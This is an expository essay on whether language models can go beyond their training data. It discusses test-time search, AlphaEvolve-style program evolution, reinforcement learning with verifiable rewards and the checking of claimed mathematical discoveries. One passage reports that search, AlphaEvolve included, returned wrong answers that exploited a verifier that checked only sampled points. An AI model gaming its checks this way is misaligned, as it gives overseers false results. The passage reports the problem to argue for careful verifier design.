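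The failure may reflect the narrow training data as much as any limit of chain of thought. If every training string has four letters, the examples fit both "shift every letter" and "shift the first four letters", and nothing in the data shows which rule the experimenters intended. A model trained on strings of varied lengths should be more likely to learn the general rule.

When the paper appeared, Sean Goedecke also objected that such small models may lack abilities that larger ones have, and that a fixed series of letter operations leaves out much of what reasoning models do, such as weighing different approaches and changing course. These are fair reasons not to apply the numbers to large models, but the basic finding still holds that correct-looking steps can depend on a close match with the training data. Results on the disguised Blocks World puzzles suggest the same about the much larger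 models of early 2024.

Tests of larger models have also found that they can combine familiar skills. In the 2023 Skill-Mix test, Yu, Kaur and colleagues gave a model a topic and several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular form of logical argument, and asked for a few sentences that showed all of them. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five. Even a very large training collection is unlikely to contain a suitable text on the chosen topic for most of these sets. GPT-4 still sometimes succeeded with five skills at once, though language models did much of the grading. Because the individual skills were familiar, this is evidence of new combinations, not new skills.

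None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026. GPT-5.4's results on newly invented maps show that newer systems can also combine known steps. It is harder to establish whether frontier models also fail abruptly on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Zhao, Tan and colleagues knew exactly which problems their models had not been trained on, because they had made all the training data themselves. Outsiders can't identify such problems for a commercial model whose training data is secret, so when it solves a strange-looking problem, they often can't tell how far it has gone beyond what it learned.

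## Search at answer time: generate, test and keep

Researchers can score a model's outputs in an invented world because they know every right answer. Elsewhere, someone or something has to pick out the good outputs. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, built his 2026 talk "AI Creativity and Discovery" around this problem. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument that models trained only on examples can produce outputs that are novel or good, but not both. Their good outputs usually owe their quality to the training material, and the models can't tell whether a really new output, which goes beyond that material, is any good.

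In Sutton's account, discovery takes three steps: generating different options (variation), testing them (evaluation), and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). He finds the same pattern in biological evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought in similar terms. Generative models already supply variation, but Sutton thinks that without evaluation a new idea "flickers away and is lost".

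Sutton exempts systems that have a way to test their output. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in the formal language Lean, so a computer can check every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run tests on the code it writes. Sutton also accepts people as evaluators, for example when a user picks the best of several generated images.

He makes one claim about producing new, good outputs and another about recognising them. Taken strictly, the claim about production is false. Nagarajan and colleagues' next-token models wrote valid family relationships that were absent from their training data, without any step that tested the outputs, and the generator in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game wins without any feedback on its outputs. The claim about recognition is stronger. If a model writes a million proofs and one is correct, nobody has learned anything until someone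 identifies the correct one.

### Whether a model can check its own work

Sutton's criticism applies to models that don't evaluate their output while they run. It applies less clearly to models that reason at length in writing, because they can test their own ideas as they go.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A person looking for the factors of 8,633 might have to try 23 prime numbers before reaching 89, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Within one answer, a model can write down a candidate, test it and try another if it fails, carrying out all of Sutton's steps by predicting one token after another.

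Early models often reviewed their own answers badly when they had no outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, because it introduced more errors than it corrected. Newer models have been trained with rewards for correct final answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they would do.

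Judging quality is harder than checking a calculation. The model judge in Tutone and colleagues' study gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity. A model can therefore supply some of the evaluation Sutton asks for, but its judgement is most useful when it can break the question into short steps.

Many systems use a separate verifier, a procedure that checks whether a candidate output is correct, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. In test-time search, a system generates many candidates while answering and uses an evaluation to choose among them or guide further attempts.

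### What repeated attempts cost

Suppose that a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and that a verifier recognises every correct answer. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is small, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of success. The table shows the cost if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens:

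| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million |

Search therefore turns an improbable answer into an expensive one. A company might well pay $300,000 for a valuable proof, although a model that finds it once in a million attempts looks useless to someone who asks only once. (These costs leave out the checking, which is cheap for a formal proof but not for a drug.)

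Selection can raise the probability of an output only by a limited factor. If a model writes a particular output with probability p, the chance that it appears among k attempts is at most k × p, and no method of choosing among them can make it more likely than that. Choosing one of k candidates therefore adds at most log₂ k bits of information, which is about 21.5 bits for three million candidates.

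In the earlier example of the 1,000-token proof, the untrained network would need about 15,600 bits of selection to find the proof, far more than any search could supply. Training removes nearly all of that requirement. The trained model gets each token right 99% of the time, so it needs only 14.5 bits from search. About 70,000 attempts would give it a 95% chance of writing the proof, at a cost of roughly $700.

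Keeping partial progress can make search much cheaper. Suppose a better program needs three changes, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. The chance of finding all three in one attempt is one in a million, so a 95% chance of success takes about three million attempts. If the verifier can detect each improvement, the search can keep it and look for the next. About 400 attempts per change are then enough, and at $0.10 per attempt the cost falls from $300,000 to about $120. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the need to accumulate improvements as one reason for not just asking a model for a perfect algorithm. But the saving disappears if the changes help only in combination, because the score doesn't improve until all three are in place.

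### Best-of-n sampling

In the simplest kind of search, a model makes many independent attempts and a program keeps the one with the best score. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems with tests for checking solutions. An open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it produced at least one passing solution for 56%.

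An average success rate doesn't tell us how far more attempts will help. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half of a collection and no chance in the other half. Its average is 10%. If every problem had that chance, 50 attempts would solve more than 99% of them, but in this case the model can never get beyond 50%. (Researchers also compare pass@k before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether the training adds abilities.)

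Best-of-n sampling needs a way to identify the best answer. Where no automatic test existed, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and, separately, using another model to score the candidates. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred candidates, although the share of problems with at least one correct candidate kept growing.

### Tree search

Tree search evaluates unfinished answers, so it can drop a bad start before generating the rest. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Tree of Thoughts* with the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 2, 5, 8 and 11, one solution is (11 − 5) × (8 ÷ 2).

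A solution takes three operations, each of which replaces two numbers with their result. At each stage, GPT-4 proposed possible operations and judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. Starting from 2, 5, 8 and 11, for example, subtracting 5 from 11 leaves 2, 6 and 8, which can make 24, but adding 2 and 5 leaves 7, 8 and 11, which can't. The program kept the five most promising partial solutions and continued from those.

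| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with written steps | 4% | – |
| 100 attempts with written steps, counting any success | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree search | 74% | $0.74 |

GPT-4 thus judged partial solutions well enough to beat 100 complete attempts, even though those counted as a success if any one of them was right. But the experiment is useful evidence only about self-evaluation, not discovery, because there are fewer than 4,000 ways to choose the puzzle's operations and an ordinary program can try them all in an instant.

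AlphaProof uses tree search to try possible steps in a proof, and the proof checker Lean rejects any that are invalid. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and, with a separate geometry system, reached the silver-medal standard. Some problems took it up to three days, far longer than contestants get. During that time it also kept training on variations of the problem, so search was not the only reason for its success.

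### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search repeatedly changes its best candidates and keeps the improvements. With language models, the candidates are usually programs, even when the goal is a mathematical object. A short program can describe a large regular pattern that would be hard to find by changing the object one piece at a time.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, showed that this kind of search can lead to new mathematics. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension where no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. It evolved a function of at most 10 to 20 lines and typically needed millions of samples from a fairly small language model.

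Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole programs of several hundred lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation program that gives every candidate a score.
2. The system selects a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with other successful programs and their scores.
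3. A language model proposes changes to the selected program.
4. The evaluation program runs the new version and scores it.
5. The system stores the new version with its score and starts again from step 2.

The database keeps different kinds of programs because a search that always builds on the current best program can get stuck. The language model's parameters don't change during the search, so Sutton's selective retention happens in the database.

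The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method multiplies pairs of numbers 64 times. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one for complex numbers that needs 48. Strassen's method is valuable because it can be used repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be used this way.

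The language models improved a numerical search program through 15 rounds of changes, and that program found the method with 48 multiplications. By LeCun's definition, this combination is no longer a pure language model. But next-token predictors wrote the changes that made the program good enough to find the method, and ordinary algebra can confirm that the method is correct.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples instead of FunSearch's millions, but they don't say how much this costs. Using about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate can also be worthwhile. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

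Google DeepMind also uses the system outside mathematics, and its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms the system optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to a larger set of 67 mathematical problems. They usually asked it to evolve a program that searches for a good construction within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to a language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates. For one inequality, many runs with a small model beat the best published bound for a few dollars in model fees.

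They also asked for programs that work for every size of a problem. A Kakeya set in a finite grid contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want such sets to be as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that works for infinitely many prime grid sizes. The search could test only a finite number of these sizes, but a second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works for all of them and derived a formula for the size of the sets. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean. The new sets are only slightly smaller than the best ones known before.

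Researchers have used similar methods to find other constructions that a computer can check. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) raised the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers. One of these is the size of the smallest group of people that must include either three who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised its lower bound from 60 to 61 by finding an arrangement of 60 people with neither. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, to look for grids with as many ones as possible that avoid certain patterns.

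Other successors try to search more efficiently. According to *FrugalEvo* (2026), AdaEvolve and EvoX adjust their search strategy as they go, while CORAL and SwarmResearch coordinate several programming agents. *The Little Scientist* (2026) notes that CodeEvolve, another open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems in its own reported results. *LEVI* (2026) puts the cost of a run with earlier open systems at up to $30. LEVI uses small models for most of the work and larger ones for occasional new approaches. It scored best on six of seven computer-systems problems, at a third to a seventh of the cost of published runs with leading models.

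### Whether evolution beats plain sampling

Evolutionary systems are complicated, and their developers have not always compared them with simpler methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes that comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The researchers gave each method $20 per problem and used models from the same Gemini 2.5 family.

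One simple method was best-of-n sampling. The other, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs and puts a random selection of those that ran without errors into the prompt for the next batch. It doesn't favour programs with high scores. The evolutionary system was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. Best-of-n sampling matched or beat it on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are some of the results:

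| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Best-of-n | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

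AlphaEvolve's figures come from its original tests, which had an unknown but probably larger budget. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences may be due to chance. The sphere problem suggests that searches with small budgets can fall far short when a good answer must build on earlier constructions.

The way people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to let the search cover more kinds of function, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them. The people who set up the search therefore deserve some of the credit for such discoveries.

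A more recent circle-packing result also looks weaker when compared with its starting point. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a packing program at a cost of $27.72, and reported ten new records. But the starting program had already beaten all ten old records before the first call to the language model. The old records were also poor. Four of them were for more than 101 circles but were lower than the record for 101, even though adding a tiny circle to a packing can only raise the total.

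The language model improved the program in the first five rounds, raising its total over 12 packing problems from 59.39 to 59.96 for $4.96. The next nine rounds cost $22.76 and added only 0.02, so returns can diminish quickly even when the verifier works perfectly.

### Where search fails

Search looks for whatever scores well, so if the verifier has an error, the search may return a wrong answer that exploits it. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this and call for carefully designed verifiers. For example, if a function must never fall below zero but the verifier checks only 1,000 points, a program can get a high score with a function that dips below zero between them. A longer search is more likely to find such a loophole, so more computation makes the problem worse. Sander's verifier shared no code with the packing program and rejected even the smallest overlap between circles.

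Even rare errors matter when correct answers are rarer. If a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If one attempt in a million is correct (p) and the test passes one wrong answer in 10,000 (f), three million attempts yield about three correct answers and 300 wrong ones that pass. Only about 1% of the accepted answers are correct, and making more attempts doesn't change that share. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument and reports that weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed incomplete tests, so extra attempts could not always make up for a weaker model.

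A noisy score causes a similar problem, because a candidate may get the best score by luck. Gideoni and colleagues tested automatically designed procedures for using language models to solve competition mathematics. The procedures that won the search had scored well in it, but on new problems they all did worse than taking the most common of several answers.

Search also wastes money if a model keeps making the same mistake. Raghunathan points out that this often happens in repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Variety can matter more than individual quality. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better with a mixture of strong and cheap models than with strong ones alone, possibly because the cheap ones suggested different approaches.

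A hint can sometimes help a search succeed when the chance of success is otherwise too small for any reasonable number of attempts. For every point in a finite grid, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. For square grids of q² points, mathematicians knew how to build such sets that leave out about q^1.5 points when q is the square of a prime. AlphaEvolve's sets at first left out only about q × log q. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of a million. When the researchers told AlphaEvolve that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known size.

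Georgiev and colleagues (2025) conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Their judgement concerns one system, but it fits the calculation above, which shows that selection can make a rare idea easier to find but can't add many bits to what the model already makes likely.

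Many fields have no cheap test. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) cites the view that many scientific problems are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. That description fits packings and proofs, but fits medicines and historical explanations much less well. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. At $100 per laboratory test, testing the three million candidates in the earlier example would cost $300 million, a thousand times as much as generating them.

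### Searching without a question

All these methods start with a problem that someone has chosen. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes a background search for connections nobody has asked about, much as people sometimes have an insight while thinking about nothing in particular. A program would pick two stored facts or concepts at random, and a language model would look for a surprising link between them. A second model would score the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The system would save the best ideas and use them in later combinations.

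Gwern offers this as a possible explanation for why language models had not yet produced a real breakthrough, though the discoveries of 2026 have called that premise into question. The essay describes the method but does not test it. The main drawback is that nearly all random combinations are worthless. Gwern guesses, from a loose comparison with the human brain, that the background search might use up to 20 times as much computation as ordinary work, and calls this the "daydreaming tax". Few users would pay for it, but a company might, to produce training data for cheaper models.

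A million stored facts form about 500 billion pairs. At one cent per pair, trying them all would cost $5 billion. Sampling would be affordable if good pairs were common enough. If one pair in a million led to a valuable idea, each one would cost about $10,000 to generate. But a critic that wrongly approved 1% of the other pairs would pass 10,000 worthless ideas for every valuable one, so people would still have to do most of the sorting.

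## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the pretrained model

Search at answer time usually leaves the model unchanged, so a problem that takes 300 attempts today will take about 300 again tomorrow. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses the verifier during training, to make the model more likely to answer correctly later.

### How the training works

One round of training has these steps:

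1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, to a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
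5. The changed model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

A common method called GRPO calculates the advantage like this:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, calculated from the rewards without a written solution for the model to copy.

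RLVR in effect stores the results of search in the model's parameters. Suppose it raises the chance of solving a type of problem from 1% to 50% per attempt. A 95% chance of success then takes five attempts instead of 300, which costs $0.50 instead of $30 at the earlier price of $0.10 per attempt. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can also teach a model to solve problems that the base model would not solve in any realistic number of attempts.

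### The case that training only sharpens

The best-known evidence against new abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They also ran tests on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

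With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

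| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was far more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it could solve slightly fewer problems when given 256 attempts. The problems solved before and after training were also largely the same. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the model it was trained from had not solved.

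Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger model. A Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested.

Correct final answers at large k may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly. The programming results follow the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Guessing probably explains only a small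 part of the base models' success.

However, the paper's claim that base models consistently do better at large k is too strong. In its comparison of six training algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, all six trained models solved between one and six more problems than the base model at k = 256.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that some questions gained a verified correct answer after RLVR and others lost one. Across the models and benchmarks studied, the losses outnumbered the gains.

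### An answer that is never sampled

A theoretical argument also supports the sharpening view. RLVR can reward only answers that the model writes during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the average reward is zero, so every advantage is also zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal.

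If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, about one in 600 groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one, compared with about one in 20 groups of 512. If the chance is one in a billion, a group of either size will almost never contain a correct answer.

Training can't reward an answer whose probability is exactly zero, and some researchers conclude that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its original support (the answers to which it gives nonzero probability). That support already includes every possible proof, so the real limit is the number of samples. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes measuring "effective" support, meaning whether a model produces correct solutions often enough to find them within a realistic sampling budget.

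Even this limit applies only to learning from one problem in isolation. All problems share the same parameters, so a reward for solving an easy problem can make the solution to a hard one more likely. Suppose that a solution is correct only if every step is correct, and that the steps succeed independently:

| Chance of getting a step right | Two-step problem | 20-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1 in a million |
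| 70% | 49% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 90% | 81% | 12% |

A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will almost certainly fail a 20-step problem in all 1,024 attempts. But it solves a quarter of two-step problems, so RLVR can use those to improve its accuracy on individual steps. Once that accuracy reaches 90%, the model solves the 20-step problem about once in eight attempts, even though training never rewarded a 20-step answer.

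*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) calls this exponential fall in success the "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that RLVR overcomes it by improving existing skills. On this account, the two sides partly describe the same process. RLVR only improves steps the model could already take, but the model can then solve problems that it could not solve in practice before.

### Problems that the base model could not solve

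Some experiments start with problems that the base model fails at every k tested. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite an early example, ProRL, in which long training runs improved results on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. Their own experiment uses tasks based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write a sorting program in a language the researchers invented, so it can't have seen programs in that language before.

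They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 742 problems and tested it on another 100. Before training, it solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR made no progress because every answer failed. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases each program passed. This had stopped helping after about 100 steps, and complete solutions were still very rare.

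When training went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model made little visible progress for about 450 steps. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all 100 test problems. Lucky guessing is an implausible explanation because each program had to pass every test case.

The method failed on a harder group of Manufactoria problems, where the model never wrote a complete solution, even with partial credit. Practising first on easier problems that involved recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the target problems, but practice of similar difficulty on treating colours as binary numbers did not.

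In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for shortening strings of letters, a task that let them check every step as well as the final answer. For example, one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The training text showed only one rule at a time. In the RLVR stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended on the format and the final letter.

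The problems had five levels of difficulty. The ordinary solution fitted within the token limit at level 1, but exceeded it by more steps at each higher level. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RLVR on levels 1 to 3, the model could reliably solve problems from levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

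It did this by learning valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in a single step. These shortcuts became more common than the original rules after about 12,500 training iterations, and the model reused them on different problems. When Abdulsalam and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate only its own successful answers, it produced many more invalid shortcuts, because a successful answer can contain a bad step. RLVR also makes steps less likely if they are more common in failed answers.

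The token limit makes the base model look weaker than it was. The model had learned all the rules needed for the hardest problems but had too few tokens to apply them one at a time. Even so, the shortcuts were correct steps that its training text did not contain. A Qwen3 model trained to simplify logical circuits showed the same pattern.

### Learning to combine skills

RLVR may also teach a model to combine skills it previously used only separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model several functions that change strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, then applying f and then g to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The model first learned the functions one by one. After RLVR on pairs of functions, it could apply new pairs and longer chains.

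The ability to combine skills carried over to a different task once the model had learned that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains. Yuan and colleagues explain in a separate post that RLVR on single functions did not teach the model to combine them either. They also argue that pass@k studies found no new abilities because those studies used tasks the base model could already do fairly well.

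*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result for problems that chain several calculations. A model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through RLVR to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that knew the separate calculations but had seen no combined examples did not improve with RLVR.

The difference may be due to how likely the models were to succeed at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues' training included pairs, which a model may occasionally get right by chance, whereas the other experiment started with three or more parts. Qu's experiments with three small language models support this explanation. Models that could reliably perform each skill separately still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of training on combinations was enough for them to start improving.

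Models struggle more when a problem needs a new approach. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using problems that each covered a single skill. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on some new combinations of these skills, such as a moving container with gravity. It stayed near zero on problems that depended on noticing something different about the motion, such as a starting position that makes the ball repeat the same path forever.

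In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports similarly poor results on problems that need a new strategy and finds that training on separate skills often doesn't help models combine them. Programs may be easier to combine than methods of proof because a programmer can put two working parts into one simulation.

### Larger budgets and harder problems in stages

Later experiments have tested whether more training overcomes these limits. *BroRL* (2025) continues from ProRL, whose progress had levelled off after 3,000 training steps. With 16 answers per problem, further training raised the average mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02. Using 512 answers per problem worked better, raising the programming score by 1.48 points, for example, compared with 0.74 when using 16. We would expect this if larger groups include more of the rare correct answers, but we can't tell from average scores whether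 the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't.

Cai and colleagues raised the difficulty in stages. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each problem, up to 256. They then chose 20 problems near the limit of its ability and trained it on a stronger model's solutions. Finally, they used RLVR on a range of problems, including enough that the model could solve to provide rewards.

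The experiments tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters on AIME problems and MATH500. On average, the new method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the base model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. With the new method, the models solved 226 of these, but they no longer solved 38 problems that they could solve before.

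Since the models learned from a stronger model's solutions, RLVR can't account for all of the improvement. The score also counts only final answers, so some correct answers may be guesses. But ordinary RLVR also sometimes expanded the range of problems solved. For one model, it raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, while for another it lowered the score on the 2024 AIME from 53.3% to 36.7%.

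*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results after training on 48,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1024 fell on many tasks, especially in mathematics. But it rose from 34.0% to 51.0% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded.

They also compared the methods this model used before and after training. On 240 questions, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that the methods were new, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making rare methods more or less common can explain both the gains and the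 losses, even if the model learns no new methods.

A fall in pass@256 can also hide newly solved problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems it could not solve at first, but as training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. When the researchers limited updates to the problems with the fewest successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's level.

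These results show that RLVR can sometimes extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts, but that ordinary RLVR often doesn't, particularly in mathematics that the base model can already do. None of these experiments trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the leading developers' much larger training runs add.

### What this means for the argument from data

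In RLVR, the model learns from its own answers and the reward depends on whether they are correct, so the premise that training fits a model to existing text doesn't hold. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero had already surpassed human experts by learning from games they played against themselves.

Yue and colleagues argue that the base model limits what a model can do after reinforcement learning. Even if they are right, this doesn't confine the model's outputs to its training data, because a base model can already produce valid answers that its training data doesn't contain, as Nagarajan and colleagues' models did. Sharpening can also make the model give such an answer on its first attempt, when the base model would give it only once in a million attempts.

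RLVR depends on a reliable verifier. For many mathematics problems, the verifier compares the model's answer with a known one, so the training teaches methods for solving problems whose answers people already have. A proof checker can check a proof without comparing it to a known one, so training can reward a model for proving something that nobody has proved before.

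## New results and new concepts: the record so far

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a language model cannot produce anything beyond its training data. A result counts if it is correct, had not been published before, and came from the model rather than its users. AI companies announced hundreds of candidates in 2026, most of them in mathematics, where these conditions are easiest to check.

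### Checking a claimed discovery

Lean's core program, the kernel, checks proofs automatically, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A file can also define a term misleadingly. If it defines "prime" as "equal to 2", Lean will accept a proof that there is a largest prime.

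To prevent this, *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses a program called Comparator. It requires the statement and every definition behind it to be identical to a trusted copy. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.

It is harder to check that a result was not already in print. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, which was useful but not a discovery.

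One way to avoid this mistake is to test systems on results that someone has proved but kept private. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research, with short proofs that had never appeared online. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems in the second round, and referees passed at least one answer for seven of them. These answers have valid novelty but are not new to the world, since the contributors already had proofs.

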